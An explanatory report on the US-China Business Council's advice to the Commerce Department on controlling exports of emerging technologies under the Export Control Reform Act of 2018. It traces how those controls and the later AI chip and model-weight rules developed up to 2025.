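# The US-China Business Council on the Export Control Reform Act and emerging-technology export controls

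## What was the council responding to in 2018?

The US-China Business Council (USCBC) is an association of around 270 American companies that do business in China. In January 2019 it advised the US Commerce Department on how to control exports of "emerging" technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It asked for narrow controls that allies would share, and has since taken the same position on AI chips. The council was responding to a request from Commerce that came out of a debate in Congress over how China was acquiring American technology.

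### The council and its members

The US-China Business Council was founded in 1973. The government encouraged its founding, but according to a finding aid at the Ford Library Museum, the members formed it, run it and fund it through dues on a sliding scale. The council still sets dues by the parent company's revenue, and it offers members a forum to present their priorities to officials in both countries. The *USCBC Informational Brochure* (2026) gives its mission as expanding the US-China commercial relationship for the benefit of its members "and, more broadly, the US economy".

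In 2006 the US-China Business Council told the Senate Finance Committee that most of its roughly 250 members focused on exporting to China, or on making and selling goods there. New export controls burden such companies directly with licence applications, delays and lost orders, while any security benefit goes to the country as a whole. The council is therefore an interested party, though that does not make its advice wrong.

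### How dual-use controls work

Dual-use items are goods, software or technical know-how with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses their export. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress, that BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that entry and on the destination. BIS can still refuse the export of an unlisted item if the buyer is a weapons proliferator or the end use is military.

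In 2019, according to Fergusson and colleagues, listed items made up 13.7 percent of US exports by value, but only 0.4 percent of exports, worth $6.3 billion, required a licence. BIS approved about 85 percent of applications for tangible goods and denied about 1 percent. The denial rate probably understates the effect of the controls, since exporters who expect a refusal may not apply.

The controls also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Chinese nationals accounted for about 44 percent of the deemed-export licences that BIS reviewed in 2019. A new control on an AI technique could therefore require a company to get a licence before some of its own engineers worked on it.

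Most entries on the list come from four multilateral regimes, in which governments agree on what to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 members, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and no member can veto another's sale. The US government can also control an item unilaterally, but this works only if buyers can't get a comparable item from a supplier outside US control. If they can, they still get the item and the American firm loses the sale. Export-control lawyers call this outside supply "foreign availability," and Congress has told the government to consider it since 1969.

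### From investment screening to export controls

ECRA, which became law on 13 August 2018 and has no expiry date, filled the gap left when the Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed. For most of the years from 1994 to 2018, presidents had kept the dual-use controls in force under emergency powers. ECRA's sponsors also had newer concerns. At a US House hearing in March 2018, Edward Royce, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that gaps in the existing safeguards could let potential adversaries obtain know-how in AI and robotics.

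The part of ECRA on emerging technologies began in a different bill, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which Senator John Cornyn introduced in November 2017. The bill's main purpose was to widen the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. The first draft also covered outbound technology transfers. According to the National Law Review's *Proposed CFIUS Law Will Impose New Export Controls*, it would have let CFIUS review any arrangement in which a company working with critical technologies contributed "both intellectual property and associated support" to a foreign person.

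David Hanke, who worked on the draft as a member of Cornyn's staff, later testified that the clause was meant to address Chinese partners' use of joint ventures to gain industrial capabilities that CFIUS might have stopped them from buying outright (Hanke, 2021, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). The technology was often something Commerce had already decontrolled, such as older generations of semiconductors.

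In April 2018, Kevin Wolf of the law firm Akin Gump, who had run export-control policy at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, described two camps to a House subcommittee (Wolf 2018, *Perspectives on Reform of the CFIUS Review Process*). One camp held that officials need the power to look inside most deals because they cannot know in advance which new technologies will matter. The other wanted officials first to do "the hard work of identifying the specific technologies of concern" and then to control those. Without that tailoring, it argued, foreign partners would turn to companies in allied countries, and some American multinationals would move development abroad. Wolf thought that export controls, with more resources, could handle technology transfer better than CFIUS could. Derek Scissors, who also submitted testimony, was more sceptical. He said that existing export controls had failed to inhibit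 China's acquisition of technology, and that better ones had to be "actionable, not merely asserted as the superior option" (Scissors 2018).

Congress sided with the second camp. On 22 May 2018, the software trade group BSA welcomed a Senate substitute text that replaced CFIUS review of foreign joint ventures with an export-control process (BSA 2018). House and Senate negotiators then moved that process from FIRRMA into ECRA, where it became Section 1758.

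Accounts of why this happened differ. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) credits a consensus that the CFIUS clause would have caught many harmless ventures, yet missed the same technology whenever an American company simply sold it. Hanke blames lobbying by companies with large operations in China, which "aggressively opposed" even a narrow version. He adds that CFIUS lost the power to decide for itself which technologies were critical because of a last burst of lobbying. Hanke was defending a draft he had worked on, and Akin Gump advises companies subject to the controls. Both explanations can be true, since companies had a commercial reason to make an argument that also had merit.

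Other business groups took a public position on the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018) wrote to the committees in April that CFIUS should deal only with inbound investment and leave outbound technology to export controls. Eleven associations, including the Chamber but not the council, repeated the point in a joint letter in May, which the Business Roundtable published.

### What the council said before the law passed

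The council's fullest statement on these questions before the law passed appears to be a submission to the US Trade Representative, who was investigating Chinese technology-transfer practices under a trade law, Section 301. It was dated 28 September 2017, about six weeks before Cornyn introduced FIRRMA. The US-China Business Council's *Section 301 Investigation* (2017) treated forced transfer as a real problem: nearly 20 percent of the companies in the council's survey had received a request to transfer technology in the previous three years. The council supported CFIUS reviews for legitimate security concerns, but it urged caution about extending them to new kinds of "business arrangements" and did not think CFIUS was the right way to address every concern about joint ventures and technology transfer. It warned that extending the reviews would encourage China to use national security even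 more broadly against foreign companies. It also asked Washington to work with its trading partners on China's policies. These views bear on FIRRMA's outbound clause, but the security passage is about investment review and does not propose a design for export controls.

The council commented again on 27 June 2018, when President Trump settled a dispute inside his administration. According to reports summarised by the law firm Covington (2018), Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin favoured FIRRMA and stronger export controls, while the trade advisers Robert Lighthizer and Peter Navarro wanted immediate restrictions under emergency powers. Trump sided with Mnuchin. In the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Statement on President Trump’s Decision Regarding Investment Restrictions* (2018), its president, John Frisbie, welcomed the use of existing tools and asked that security restrictions be "as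 narrowly applied as possible and tied to credible, identified security risks". He wanted the government to follow that principle in carrying out FIRRMA and in the review of export controls that Trump had called for.

Two submissions on tariffs repeated the request almost word for word. In the US-China Business Council's *Section 301 Proposed Determination of Action* (2018), dated 29 June, the council added that "undefined and broad" appeals to national security damaged American credibility and validated China's own use of the same justification. In its *Section 301 Determination* (2018), dated 27 July, it argued that if the United States acted alone, American companies would be exposed to retaliation and lose market share. The council later made a similar argument against unilateral export controls.

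Frisbie's statement fills less than a page, and the submissions contain only a few sentences on export controls within a long argument about trade. None of these texts discusses ECRA's provisions. When Congress passed the law, the council had publicly stated a general principle but, as far as its published statements show, had no position on what should count as an emerging technology.

### Section 1758, step by step

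Section 1758, as it stands in the US Code, sets up a procedure and leaves the choice of technologies to the executive branch. The president must establish a "regular, ongoing interagency process" that includes the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The process must identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential" to US national security and that existing controls do not cover. Congress defined neither "emerging" nor "foundational". According to Hanke, the drafters associated "emerging" with cutting-edge work at start-ups and other small companies, and "foundational" with mature technologies that Commerce had downgraded but whose know-how still mattered.

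The agencies must draw on public information, classified information, what CFIUS learns from its cases, and advice from Commerce's technical advisory committees. They must also take three factors into account:

- the development of the technologies in foreign countries;
- the effect that controls may have on their development in the United States;
- how effective controls would be in limiting their spread to foreign countries.

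Officials only had to take these factors into account, which is a weak constraint. As Akin Gump noted, they may control a technology that foreign companies are also developing. But a company or association that opposed a control could cite the factors, as well as ECRA's statement of policy, in which Congress said that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective". Congress also required a notice and comment period, during which outsiders could formally make their case.

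Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce sets the level of control, considering the destination, the end use and the end user. It has wide discretion, but it must require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, which China is under. Commerce may make exceptions, for instance for finished products that a company generally sells to its customers, or for contributions to standards bodies. Otherwise, once a technology is identified, exporting it to China requires a licence, so companies selling there had most to gain or lose at the identification stage.

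The State Department must then propose each identified technology to the relevant multilateral regime. If the regime has not added the technology after three years, the responsible agency head "may determine" whether national security warrants keeping the unilateral control. Hanke described the unilateral phase as limited to three years, but the statute sets no date on which the control lapses.

BIS already had much of this power. It could impose unilateral controls, and in 2012 it had created a special category for sensitive items not yet on the control list, with three years to persuade other governments to control them too. Congress now required BIS to look for such technologies and gave it a set of tests to apply. It also linked the controls to investment screening. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Invites Comment on Identifying Emerging Technologies Subject to New Export Controls* (2018) pointed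 out that any technology controlled under Section 1758 would count as a "critical technology" under FIRRMA. A start-up working on it could then face CFIUS review of even a minority foreign investment, as well as export licence requirements.

### The notice of November 2018

BIS put its first questions to the public on 19 November 2018, in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for information that comes before any draft rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), officials asked for comment on seven subjects:

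1. how to define emerging technology;
2. what criteria would pick out the specific technologies that matter to national security;
3. what sources could help to identify them;
4. which further categories deserved review;
5. how far development had got in the United States and elsewhere;
6. how controls would affect American technological leadership;
7. any other approach, including how mature a technology should be before the government considers controlling it.

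BIS listed 14 categories in which it would look for emerging technologies to control: biotechnology; AI and machine learning; positioning, navigation and timing; microprocessors; advanced computing; data analytics; quantum information and sensing; logistics; additive manufacturing; robotics; brain-computer interfaces; hypersonics; advanced materials; and advanced surveillance.

The AI category had the longest list of examples, with 11 entries. Eight were methods or fields of research: neural networks and deep learning, evolutionary computation, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, speech and audio processing, natural language processing, and planning. The others were audio and video manipulation such as deepfakes, AI cloud technologies, and AI chipsets. Some entries were illustrated with everyday commercial software, including machine translation and scheduling. A control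 on the whole category would have covered most of the AI that American companies were then selling.

BIS called the categories in its notice "representative" and said it was looking for specific technologies within them that it could control without harming American leadership. It did not seek to extend its authority to fundamental research, and it left foundational technologies to a later notice. But companies could not tell from the notice which items on the list BIS was likely to control.

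Comments were due by 19 December. After requests for more time, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the deadline to 10 January 2019, and the council submitted its comment that month.

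## What did the council ask Commerce to do in January 2019?

The US-China Business Council filed its comment, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), on 10 January 2019, the last day BIS accepted comments. In four pages, the council asked BIS to keep the list of newly controlled technologies short, to hold back any control that other governments did not share, and to consult companies before and after each rule. It justified most of these requests by citing BIS's own stated aim of avoiding harm to American technological leadership, but gave no figures for the harm it expected.

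### A narrow list

The council wanted controls only on technologies "truly essential" to national security, by which it primarily meant those that sustain American military advantages. It asked BIS to look for them in the areas that the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence identify in annual reports required by Congress. The council said that each of BIS's 14 categories includes devices and systems with thousands of subcomponents, most of which do not affect national security and are already available outside the United States. It therefore asked officials to judge individual components and subcomponents instead of whole categories.

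It also asked BIS not to control "completed products" developed with a covered technology. The council did not explain why, but James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the case in a comment on the same notice, *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. Lewis argued that taking apart a commercial product is less of a concern than acquiring intellectual property and know-how. His example was the robotics firm Kuka, which Germany had let a Chinese company buy, a decision it later regretted. He thought sales of factory robots to legitimate users should generally go ahead.

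To keep the list narrow, the council asked BIS to screen subcomponents case by case. It suggested considering commercial availability, economic growth, the effect on industry, and whether a control would work. None of these factors covers the damage an adversary could do with a technology, so only the initial test of military advantage would address that. The council also wanted companies to be able to ask whether a proposed control would cover something they were thinking of developing.

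The council made these requests because it expected export controls to reduce research spending. A company that may need a licence to sell a product abroad expects to earn less from it, and may decide not to develop it. The council said such worries were already affecting companies' decisions, though it gave no examples, and that the lost research would have "severe implications for US national security". It did not explain how commercial research affects security. According to Lewis, the innovations that will shape military power now come largely from commercial companies. If those companies did less research, the armed forces would have less to draw on.

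The Semiconductor Industry Association (2019), which represents American chipmakers, reported that some multinational customers were already designing American chips out of their products because they doubted that American companies would remain reliable suppliers, though export controls were not always the reason.

### Foreign availability

The council argued that new controls, however narrow, would work only if a technology was available exclusively in the United States or if the multilateral regimes placed similar controls on it. It asked BIS to make foreign availability a "critical part" of choosing technologies and to publish a plan for assessing it, because the council could not tell whether BIS had such a process or the resources for one. The council was still asking for these assessments in its *USCBC Comment on 2024 and 2025 Semiconductor Rules* (2025).

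The council did not say how officials should establish that a foreign substitute exists. The Semiconductor Industry Association proposed asking American companies which competitors could replace them. It conceded that companies rarely know the technical details of a rival's product, but said they may well know who would win the order, because chip buyers often keep suppliers in two countries. But this evidence would come from companies that stand to lose sales. A rival might also win an order with an inferior product if the better one needed a licence.

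The council also warned that a unilateral control could encourage "faster development of controlled technology outside of the United States", as well as divert orders. Jason Matheny, director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gave an example in a comment dated the same day, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (Matheny, 2019). He wrote that export controls stopped Intel from shipping processors for a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight, and that China replaced them with processors of its own design. The machine then ranked as the world's fastest for two years. The case fits the council's warning, although China might have developed those processors without the control.

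### Consultation and time to adjust

The council said that companies could not estimate the effect of controls on categories as broad as those in the notice. It asked for another chance to comment after BIS had picked specific technologies and before it issued any interim or final rule. It also asked BIS to explain its reasons for each control and its policy on granting licences. The council added that some affected industries had never dealt with export controls and would need outreach.

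The council argued that companies would need time to change their supply chains, and that without it they would bring products to market later and at higher cost than competitors abroad. Because emerging technologies change quickly, it also wanted regular, funded reviews of the control list, with advice from academic experts, and a way for companies to petition to remove an item.

Officials have a reason to resist giving so much warning. Cordell Hull, who ran BIS as acting under secretary in 2019 and 2020, said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023) that advance notice lets buyers stockpile. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei reportedly stockpiled chips before a 2020 rule restricted its supply, and did not run out until late 2022. The problem could be worse for know-how, since a buyer who obtains it before a rule takes effect can keep using it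 indefinitely.

Hull also complained that companies rarely got involved early to help shape controls, and that industry was often "reflexively and completely opposed" to new ones. The council was more constructive, since it proposed a screening process, but it did not name any technology that BIS should control.

### Foreign engineers

A broad list would also affect hiring through the deemed-export rule. The council predicted that the extra licence applications would burden both BIS and companies, and would delay or discourage research in the United States. It said foreign engineers would instead join competitors without such restrictions, and that companies in China, the European Union, India and Japan would benefit most.

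The council asked BIS to consider these effects but did not request an exemption. The Semiconductor Industry Association requested one for regular full-time employees. It argued that Congress had debated what other countries might do with American technology and had raised no concern about foreign staff at American companies. Lewis accepted that some Chinese workers would take knowledge home, but he thought the United States gained more than it lost by employing them. He also thought company safeguards and counter-espionage were better remedies than export controls.

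### What the tests would mean for AI

The council never discussed AI separately, so readers can only infer its 2019 position on AI from these general tests. AI chipsets, one of the examples in BIS's notice, can illustrate how the tests apply, though the council did not work through any such case.

A control on all AI chipsets would probably fail the test of military advantage. Matheny thought the "vast majority" of the AI chips American firms exported would not be used in ways that threatened security or human rights. A control on chips made for a particular weapon could pass, but the Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that existing rules already covered technology specific to military items.

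The request to exempt finished products is harder to apply because the council didn't define finished products or components. An AI chip could count as either, since it is a finished product to the company that sells it and a component to the company that builds it into a server.

Foreign availability depends on what counts as a comparable chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association listed foreign makers of AI chips, including Huawei's HiSilicon and Cambricon in China and Graphcore in Britain. It noted that most of the products were for inference, which means running a trained model. If any AI chip counts as comparable, foreign suppliers existed and a unilateral control would fail. If only the fastest chips for training large models count, BIS would have had to find out whether any of these companies could match the American product. A control with a high performance threshold might therefore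 pass the council's tests even though a control on all AI chips would not.

Matheny did address AI directly. He advised against most controls on AI software, because it is easy to copy and hard to define in law, and against controls on AI chips, because they would push other countries to make their own chips. He favoured controls on chipmaking equipment, because only a few firms in democratic countries can build it. American firms produced 47 percent of the world's supply, Japanese firms 30 percent and Dutch firms over 17 percent. By those figures, the equipment was not exclusive to the United States, so the council's test would have required a multilateral control.

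Judging the subcomponents of AI software may not help much in deciding what to control, because inspecting a component does not reveal how it will be used. Hull, who admitted to struggling with how to define the scope of AI controls, gave the example of a phone's voice assistant. Controlling it would waste officials' time, but the same or similar technology might let soldiers launch munitions by voice.

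### Which requests went beyond the law

Some of the council's requests restated what Congress had already required in Section 1758 of ECRA or in the act's statement of policy. Others would have tightened the law or added to it.

| What the council asked for | What ECRA already provided |
|---|---|
| Control only what sustains US military advantage | A technology must be "essential" to national security, which Congress did not limit to military advantage |
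| Make foreign availability a critical part of the choice | Officials must consider development abroad, but it need not decide the outcome |
| Leave finished products alone | Commerce may exempt finished items that a company generally sells to its customers |
| Take comments on specific technologies before any interim or final rule | The identification process must include a comment period, but Commerce may impose interim controls |
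| Review the list regularly and remove outdated items | The statement of policy calls for regular updates, including removals |
| Let companies petition for removal | Section 1758 gives companies no such right |
| Delay unilateral controls until a regime approves them | The State Department must propose each technology to a regime, but the control can take effect first |

### Waiting for other governments

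The US-China Business Council wrote that a rule imposing unilateral controls "should not be implemented until the relevant multilateral regime has approved the controls". Of the council's requests, this one would have changed the law most. A control that waits for such approval is no longer unilateral, so the request amounted to giving up unilateral controls under Section 1758. Congress had plainly expected BIS to use them, since it provided for a decision after three years on the "continuation" of controls already in force.

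The request also fits poorly with the council's own test of foreign availability, under which a unilateral control can work if only the United States has the technology. The council made no exception for such cases when it asked BIS to wait. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked for the same delay but added that if BIS did act alone for clear security reasons, it should withdraw the control after three years unless it could show a compelling reason to keep it.

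The council was concerned that the State Department only had to propose a control to other governments. If those governments declined to adopt it, American companies could face the restriction alone for years while foreign suppliers took their customers.

But approval by a regime is hard to get. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, and Russia is a member. The Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) noted that the members' meeting of December 2022 produced "little more than a few grammatical changes" to the control list. Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, guessed that Russia had vetoed everything else. Relations with Russia were better when the council wrote in 2019, but the consensus rule was the same. Taken literally, the council's proposal would have let Russia block an American export control.

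Even if no member vetoes a control, Wassenaar can take several years to adopt it. Hull pointed out that a new generation of chipmaking technology arrives about every two years, so a control could come into force after the technology it covers had been superseded. Adoption might not protect American companies either, because Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's sales, and a foreign competitor could still get a licence that BIS had refused. The House committee contrasted this with CoCom, the Western export-control body of the Cold War, in which any member could block another's sale of controlled technology to the Soviet Union.

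The committee wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to act early. It understood Section 1758 to mean that the government should control a technology before fully understanding it, and lift the control once it had dealt with the risks. The committee argued that by the time Wassenaar adopts a control, the technology has already "emerged". It complained that nearly all of BIS's emerging-technology controls had come through Wassenaar, and BIS counts 46 of its 47 Section 1758 controls as multilateral. The committee also wanted officials to presume that every Chinese buyer would divert technology to military or surveillance uses. That presumption makes almost any delay dangerous, but waiting is less risky if many buyers are what they claim to be.

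Hull took a more moderate view, that controls should be "multi- or plurilateral where we can, unilateral where we must". Plurilateral controls are agreed among a few countries, outside the regimes. Hull's main example was October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on its own, then negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands and reached a deal in January 2023. In that case, acting first did not stop allies from following. But Hull added, as the council also argues, that without the deal China could have avoided the control by buying foreign equipment.

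Both sides accepted that a unilateral control weakens once foreign suppliers can fill the gap, but they disagreed on whether it is worth having in the meantime. The case for acting first is strongest for products made by a few companies in friendly countries, such as chipmaking equipment, and weaker for AI software, which people in many countries can write. An agreement among a few countries would address much of the council's concern about competitors without giving Russia a veto. Lewis had suggested such an agreement in his comment on the notice, estimating that coordination on AI might involve "only five or six nations". The council also urged BIS to work with "like-minded countries", but an agreement among a few of them would not have met its condition that a regime approve the control.

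### How other commenters answered

More than 230 organisations and individuals commented on the notice. *Defining “Emerging Technologies”*, an article by the Covington lawyers Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson in the council's magazine, *China Business Review*, summarised the industry response. It gives the lawyers' own views, not the council's. Many commenters shared the council's main concerns and wanted BIS to define "essential" narrowly, take account of foreign availability and avoid acting alone.

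The technology companies were more specific. Amazon argued that AI, data analytics, microprocessors, robotics and advanced computing were "ubiquitous" after decades of development, and so "not emerging". Google asked for an exemption from the deemed-export rule. Microsoft wanted BIS to aim controls at particular uses and users, so that companies could keep sharing research. Tesla and the National Foreign Trade Council, a trade association, called for a formal review involving members of the multilateral regimes.

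Unlike the council, the Center for Data Innovation urged Commerce to leave AI and machine learning out of the new controls altogether. According to Schwarber (2019), in *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’*, scientific societies and university associations also warned that broad controls could stifle research.

Lewis agreed with the council on narrow scope and finished products, but not on waiting for agreement in Wassenaar. He wrote that the search for agreement there should not become an "excuse" for failing to impose new controls. Where officials could not yet define a technical threshold, he proposed controls on military and security users in China, which was close to what Microsoft wanted. These controls would deal with Hull's voice-assistant problem, but they require officials to know who the real user is. The House committee doubted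 that officials could know this, because Chinese policy encourages the transfer of civilian technology to the armed forces.

### Craig Allen's remarks in March 2019

The council's president, Craig Allen, returned to the subject at a Stanford University seminar on 11 March 2019. According to the university's own account, Stanford FSI's *U.S.-China Trade Dispute Likely to Morph into Technology War* (2019), Allen called the US-China dispute "a technology war, not a trade war". He said both governments had given in to exaggerated security concerns, and warned that a broad definition of emerging technologies could jeopardise hundreds of thousands of projects. The account gives no source for that number.

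Allen also warned that licensing rules would cover exchanges of students and professors. The notice did not support a claim that broad, since BIS had said it did not seek to extend its authority to fundamental research.

*US controls harm innovation* (Zhu, 2019), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily*, quotes Allen as saying that "those technologies that are available domestically in China, we shouldn't control here". Stanford's account does not include the remark, and a state newspaper had reason to choose quotations critical of American policy. Still, the remark is consistent with the council's comment. Its proposal is also easier to defend than the request to wait for a regime, because an American control cannot keep from China what Chinese companies already make. It does not address technology that China lacks but could buy from Japan or Europe.

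## What did Commerce do, and how did the council respond as controls reached AI chips?

BIS used Section 1758 largely as the council had hoped. It controlled a few dozen specific technologies, nearly all jointly with other governments, and only one of the controls dealt with AI software. The controls that matter most for AI came from a separate series of chip rules, beginning in October 2022, that BIS put into force before taking comments. As those rules spread to chipmaking, customers and cloud computing, the council went from asking for clearer definitions to asking BIS to rethink the whole system.

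### The Section 1758 controls

By September 2021, BIS had identified 37 emerging technologies and added them all to its control list, according to *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (Pelter, 2021). Pelter, then the acting head of BIS, was testifying to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The multilateral regimes had adopted controls on 36 of the 37. Those controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement included quantum-resistant encryption and software for designing the masks used in advanced chipmaking.

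Pelter did not name the exception, but it was almost certainly software for analysing satellite and aerial images, which BIS restricted in January 2020. The software trains a neural network to recognise objects such as vehicles and houses. BIS required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada, and took comments only after the control was in force. BIS put the software in a temporary category it had created in 2012, and renewed the control in January 2021.

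This control was very narrow, covering one use of one kind of software and not neural networks in general. In other respects it went against what the council had asked for. BIS acted unilaterally and before hearing from companies, and the control applied to software that companies could sell as a finished product. Methods for recognising images with neural networks were widely known by 2020, so developers abroad could probably have written similar software.

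Others thought BIS was doing too little. In *Unfinished Business*, a June 2021 paper, commission staff member Rafaelof (2021) complained that BIS still had no finished list of emerging technologies and had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". The largest batch so far, 24 items published in June 2020, concerned chemical and biological weapons and did not seem to come from the 14 categories in the 2018 notice. BIS had also assigned an advisory committee to help identify technologies, but the committee's new members first met in May 2020 and had met only twice since.

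The delay also weakened investment screening, because CFIUS relied on Commerce's decisions to determine which foreign investments companies had to report. Rafaelof cited an estimate that American AI start-ups had attracted just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. With clear definitions, some of those investors would probably have had to notify CFIUS.

Pelter replied three months later that there would be no separate list because BIS was adding each technology to the existing one. The statute supports this, since Section 1758 does not mention a list. Pelter said the work was slow because officials found it hard to write a clear control while research was at an early stage, and because the United States was only one of several leaders in many fields, with China close behind. These are reasons for caution about controlling AI, but they do not address Rafaelof's point about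 investment. The narrow approach to export controls also left CFIUS with fewer deals that it was sure to hear about.

BIS made less progress on foundational technologies. In its August 2020 notice, it named none and asked the public how to define the term. In a joint letter published by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020), nineteen trade associations asked for a narrow definition tied to specific security risks and for controls shared with allies. The council had made similar requests about emerging technologies in 2019, but it did not sign the letter. In May 2022, in a proposed rule on marine toxins, BIS stopped separating "emerging" from "foundational" technologies and began to call both "Section 1758 technologies".

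In September 2024 BIS restricted exports of quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and the technology for a new type of transistor. It acted without waiting for agreement in Wassenaar, but waived the licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This was close to the agreement among a few countries that James Lewis of CSIS had suggested in 2019.

The table compares what BIS did with what the council had requested. It cannot show how much the council influenced BIS, because ECRA itself favoured multilateral controls and many other commenters had asked for the same things.

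| The council's request in 2019 | Result | What BIS did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the list narrow | Mostly met | It controlled specific technologies and none of the 14 categories as a whole |
| Make foreign availability a critical part of the choice | Partly met | Pelter said it "plays a key role", but the council was still asking for assessments in 2025 |
| Delay unilateral controls until a regime approves them | Refused as a rule, though mostly met in practice | It had regime agreement for 36 of the first 37 technologies, but kept the option of acting alone |
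| Take comments on specific technologies before any rule | Partly met | It proposed some controls first, but not the one on image analysis |
| Review the list with academic experts | Partly met | It put industry and academic experts on an advisory committee, which met rarely |

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

By 2021 BIS was relying more on controls aimed at particular buyers. Pelter counted about 420 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply. A 2020 rule also required licences for more goods if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. Pelter said this rule "addresses the objective of ECRA's foundational control requirement", so BIS was meeting some of Section 1758's aims without using its procedure.

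On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rule also limited the help Americans could give advanced Chinese chip factories. BIS issued it under ECRA's general powers, which allowed it to skip the public comment that Section 1758 requires. The council's 2019 requests had concerned the Section 1758 process, which BIS did not use for its most important AI controls.

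The council's first response was mostly about making the rule workable. In its *USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dated 13 January, the council asked BIS to define terms such as "facility", "support" and "servicing". Companies could not tell, for instance, whether a "facility" included an office where engineers designed chips, or whether an American who processed a payment was supporting a restricted factory. "Support" included shipping, but a freight company may know little about the technical details of its cargo. The council suggested that BIS publish a list of the factories covered. It said uncertainty was stopping exports well outside the rule's main target.

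The council supported "narrow, clearly defined licensing parameters" aimed at identifiable military users, and wanted BIS to develop multilateral controls "as soon as possible". It did not ask BIS to withdraw the October rule or to suspend it until a multilateral regime approved it. This was a more modest position than in 2019, when it had opposed putting unilateral controls into force at all. Washington met part of the council's request later that month, when it reached its deal with Japan and the Netherlands.

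BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) is dated 17 January 2023, but it discusses the October 2023 rules, so the council must have filed it in January 2024. By then the council was arguing that the controls were backfiring. It said gaps between national rules had cost American companies market share without keeping much technology from China. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, had no equivalent to the American limits on what citizens could do in China.

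The council also said that action by "just a small coalition of countries" did little to achieve the government's aims, and asked the government to work with all allies. Coordination with all allies is a high standard for the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which only a few countries make. The council's argument is stronger for parts and older tools, which more countries can supply.

The council's new proposals included a "sliding scale", under which BIS would raise the threshold for advanced chipmaking as the technology became common in China. BIS had set a fixed threshold, and the council expected American losses to grow as Chinese factories passed it and bought their tools elsewhere. The proposal follows from the council's view of foreign availability, but it assumes that the controls are meant to keep China a certain distance behind. If they are meant to limit how many powerful chips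 China can make, a fixed threshold may be better, because a Chinese factory might produce such chips slowly and with many defects, and American equipment could help it produce them in quantity.

The council also objected to restrictions on companies "headquartered in" China, wherever they operated. It called the phrase vague, because ownership records for private companies are often not public, and asked BIS for a regularly updated list of the companies it meant. Its smaller requests included an exemption for repairing game consoles with restricted chips, since Chinese law requires manufacturers to provide spare parts for two years.

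BIS had also asked whether it should control "infrastructure as a service", in which customers rent computing power over the internet. A Chinese company can use this to train an AI model on chips that it could not legally import. The council warned that broad controls would drive customers around the world to foreign cloud companies. It asked BIS to:

- take and consider comments before any control took effect;
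- carry out a formal assessment of the strategic and economic effects;
- coordinate with allies first;
- limit any control to a narrow, clearly defined set of entities with identifiable security risks.

### Controls on customers

In 2024 BIS proposed wider controls on exports to foreign military, intelligence and security organisations. This time it took comments before issuing a final rule, as the council had long wanted. The council had also asked for controls aimed at military users, but it objected to these because they covered every item under BIS's authority, including low-technology goods. The council's *USCBC Comments on End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024), filed on 11 October, said the proposals departed from the Biden administration's own "small yard, high fence" policy of strict controls on a small number of technologies. The council was also concerned that the proposals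 could disrupt drug development and clinical trials.

Companies would often have had to work out for themselves whether a customer fell into one of the restricted groups. In *USCBC Concerned Proposed US Export Control Rules Are Too Broad* (2024), the US-China Business Council said it wanted BIS to apply the rules only to organisations on the Entity List and products on the Commerce Control List. That would have made compliance much easier, but the rules would not have covered any military buyer that officials had not yet listed.

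The Biden administration issued several more chip rules in its last weeks. The broadest was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), as the rule is formally titled, revised the chip controls and added a control on the model weights of some advanced AI systems. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

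In early 2025 the US-China Business Council commented on two other rules, covering chipmaking equipment and the checks that chip manufacturers must make on their customers. It went further than before, saying that the controls since October 2022 had strengthened Chinese chipmakers by removing their American competitors from the market. The council shared Washington's concern about China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, and had asked Chinese regulators to revoke one of the documents behind that drive, but it thought the controls were speeding the drive up. It called on BIS to "holistically reexamine its system" instead of tightening controls each time China advanced, though it still accepted controls on military technology.

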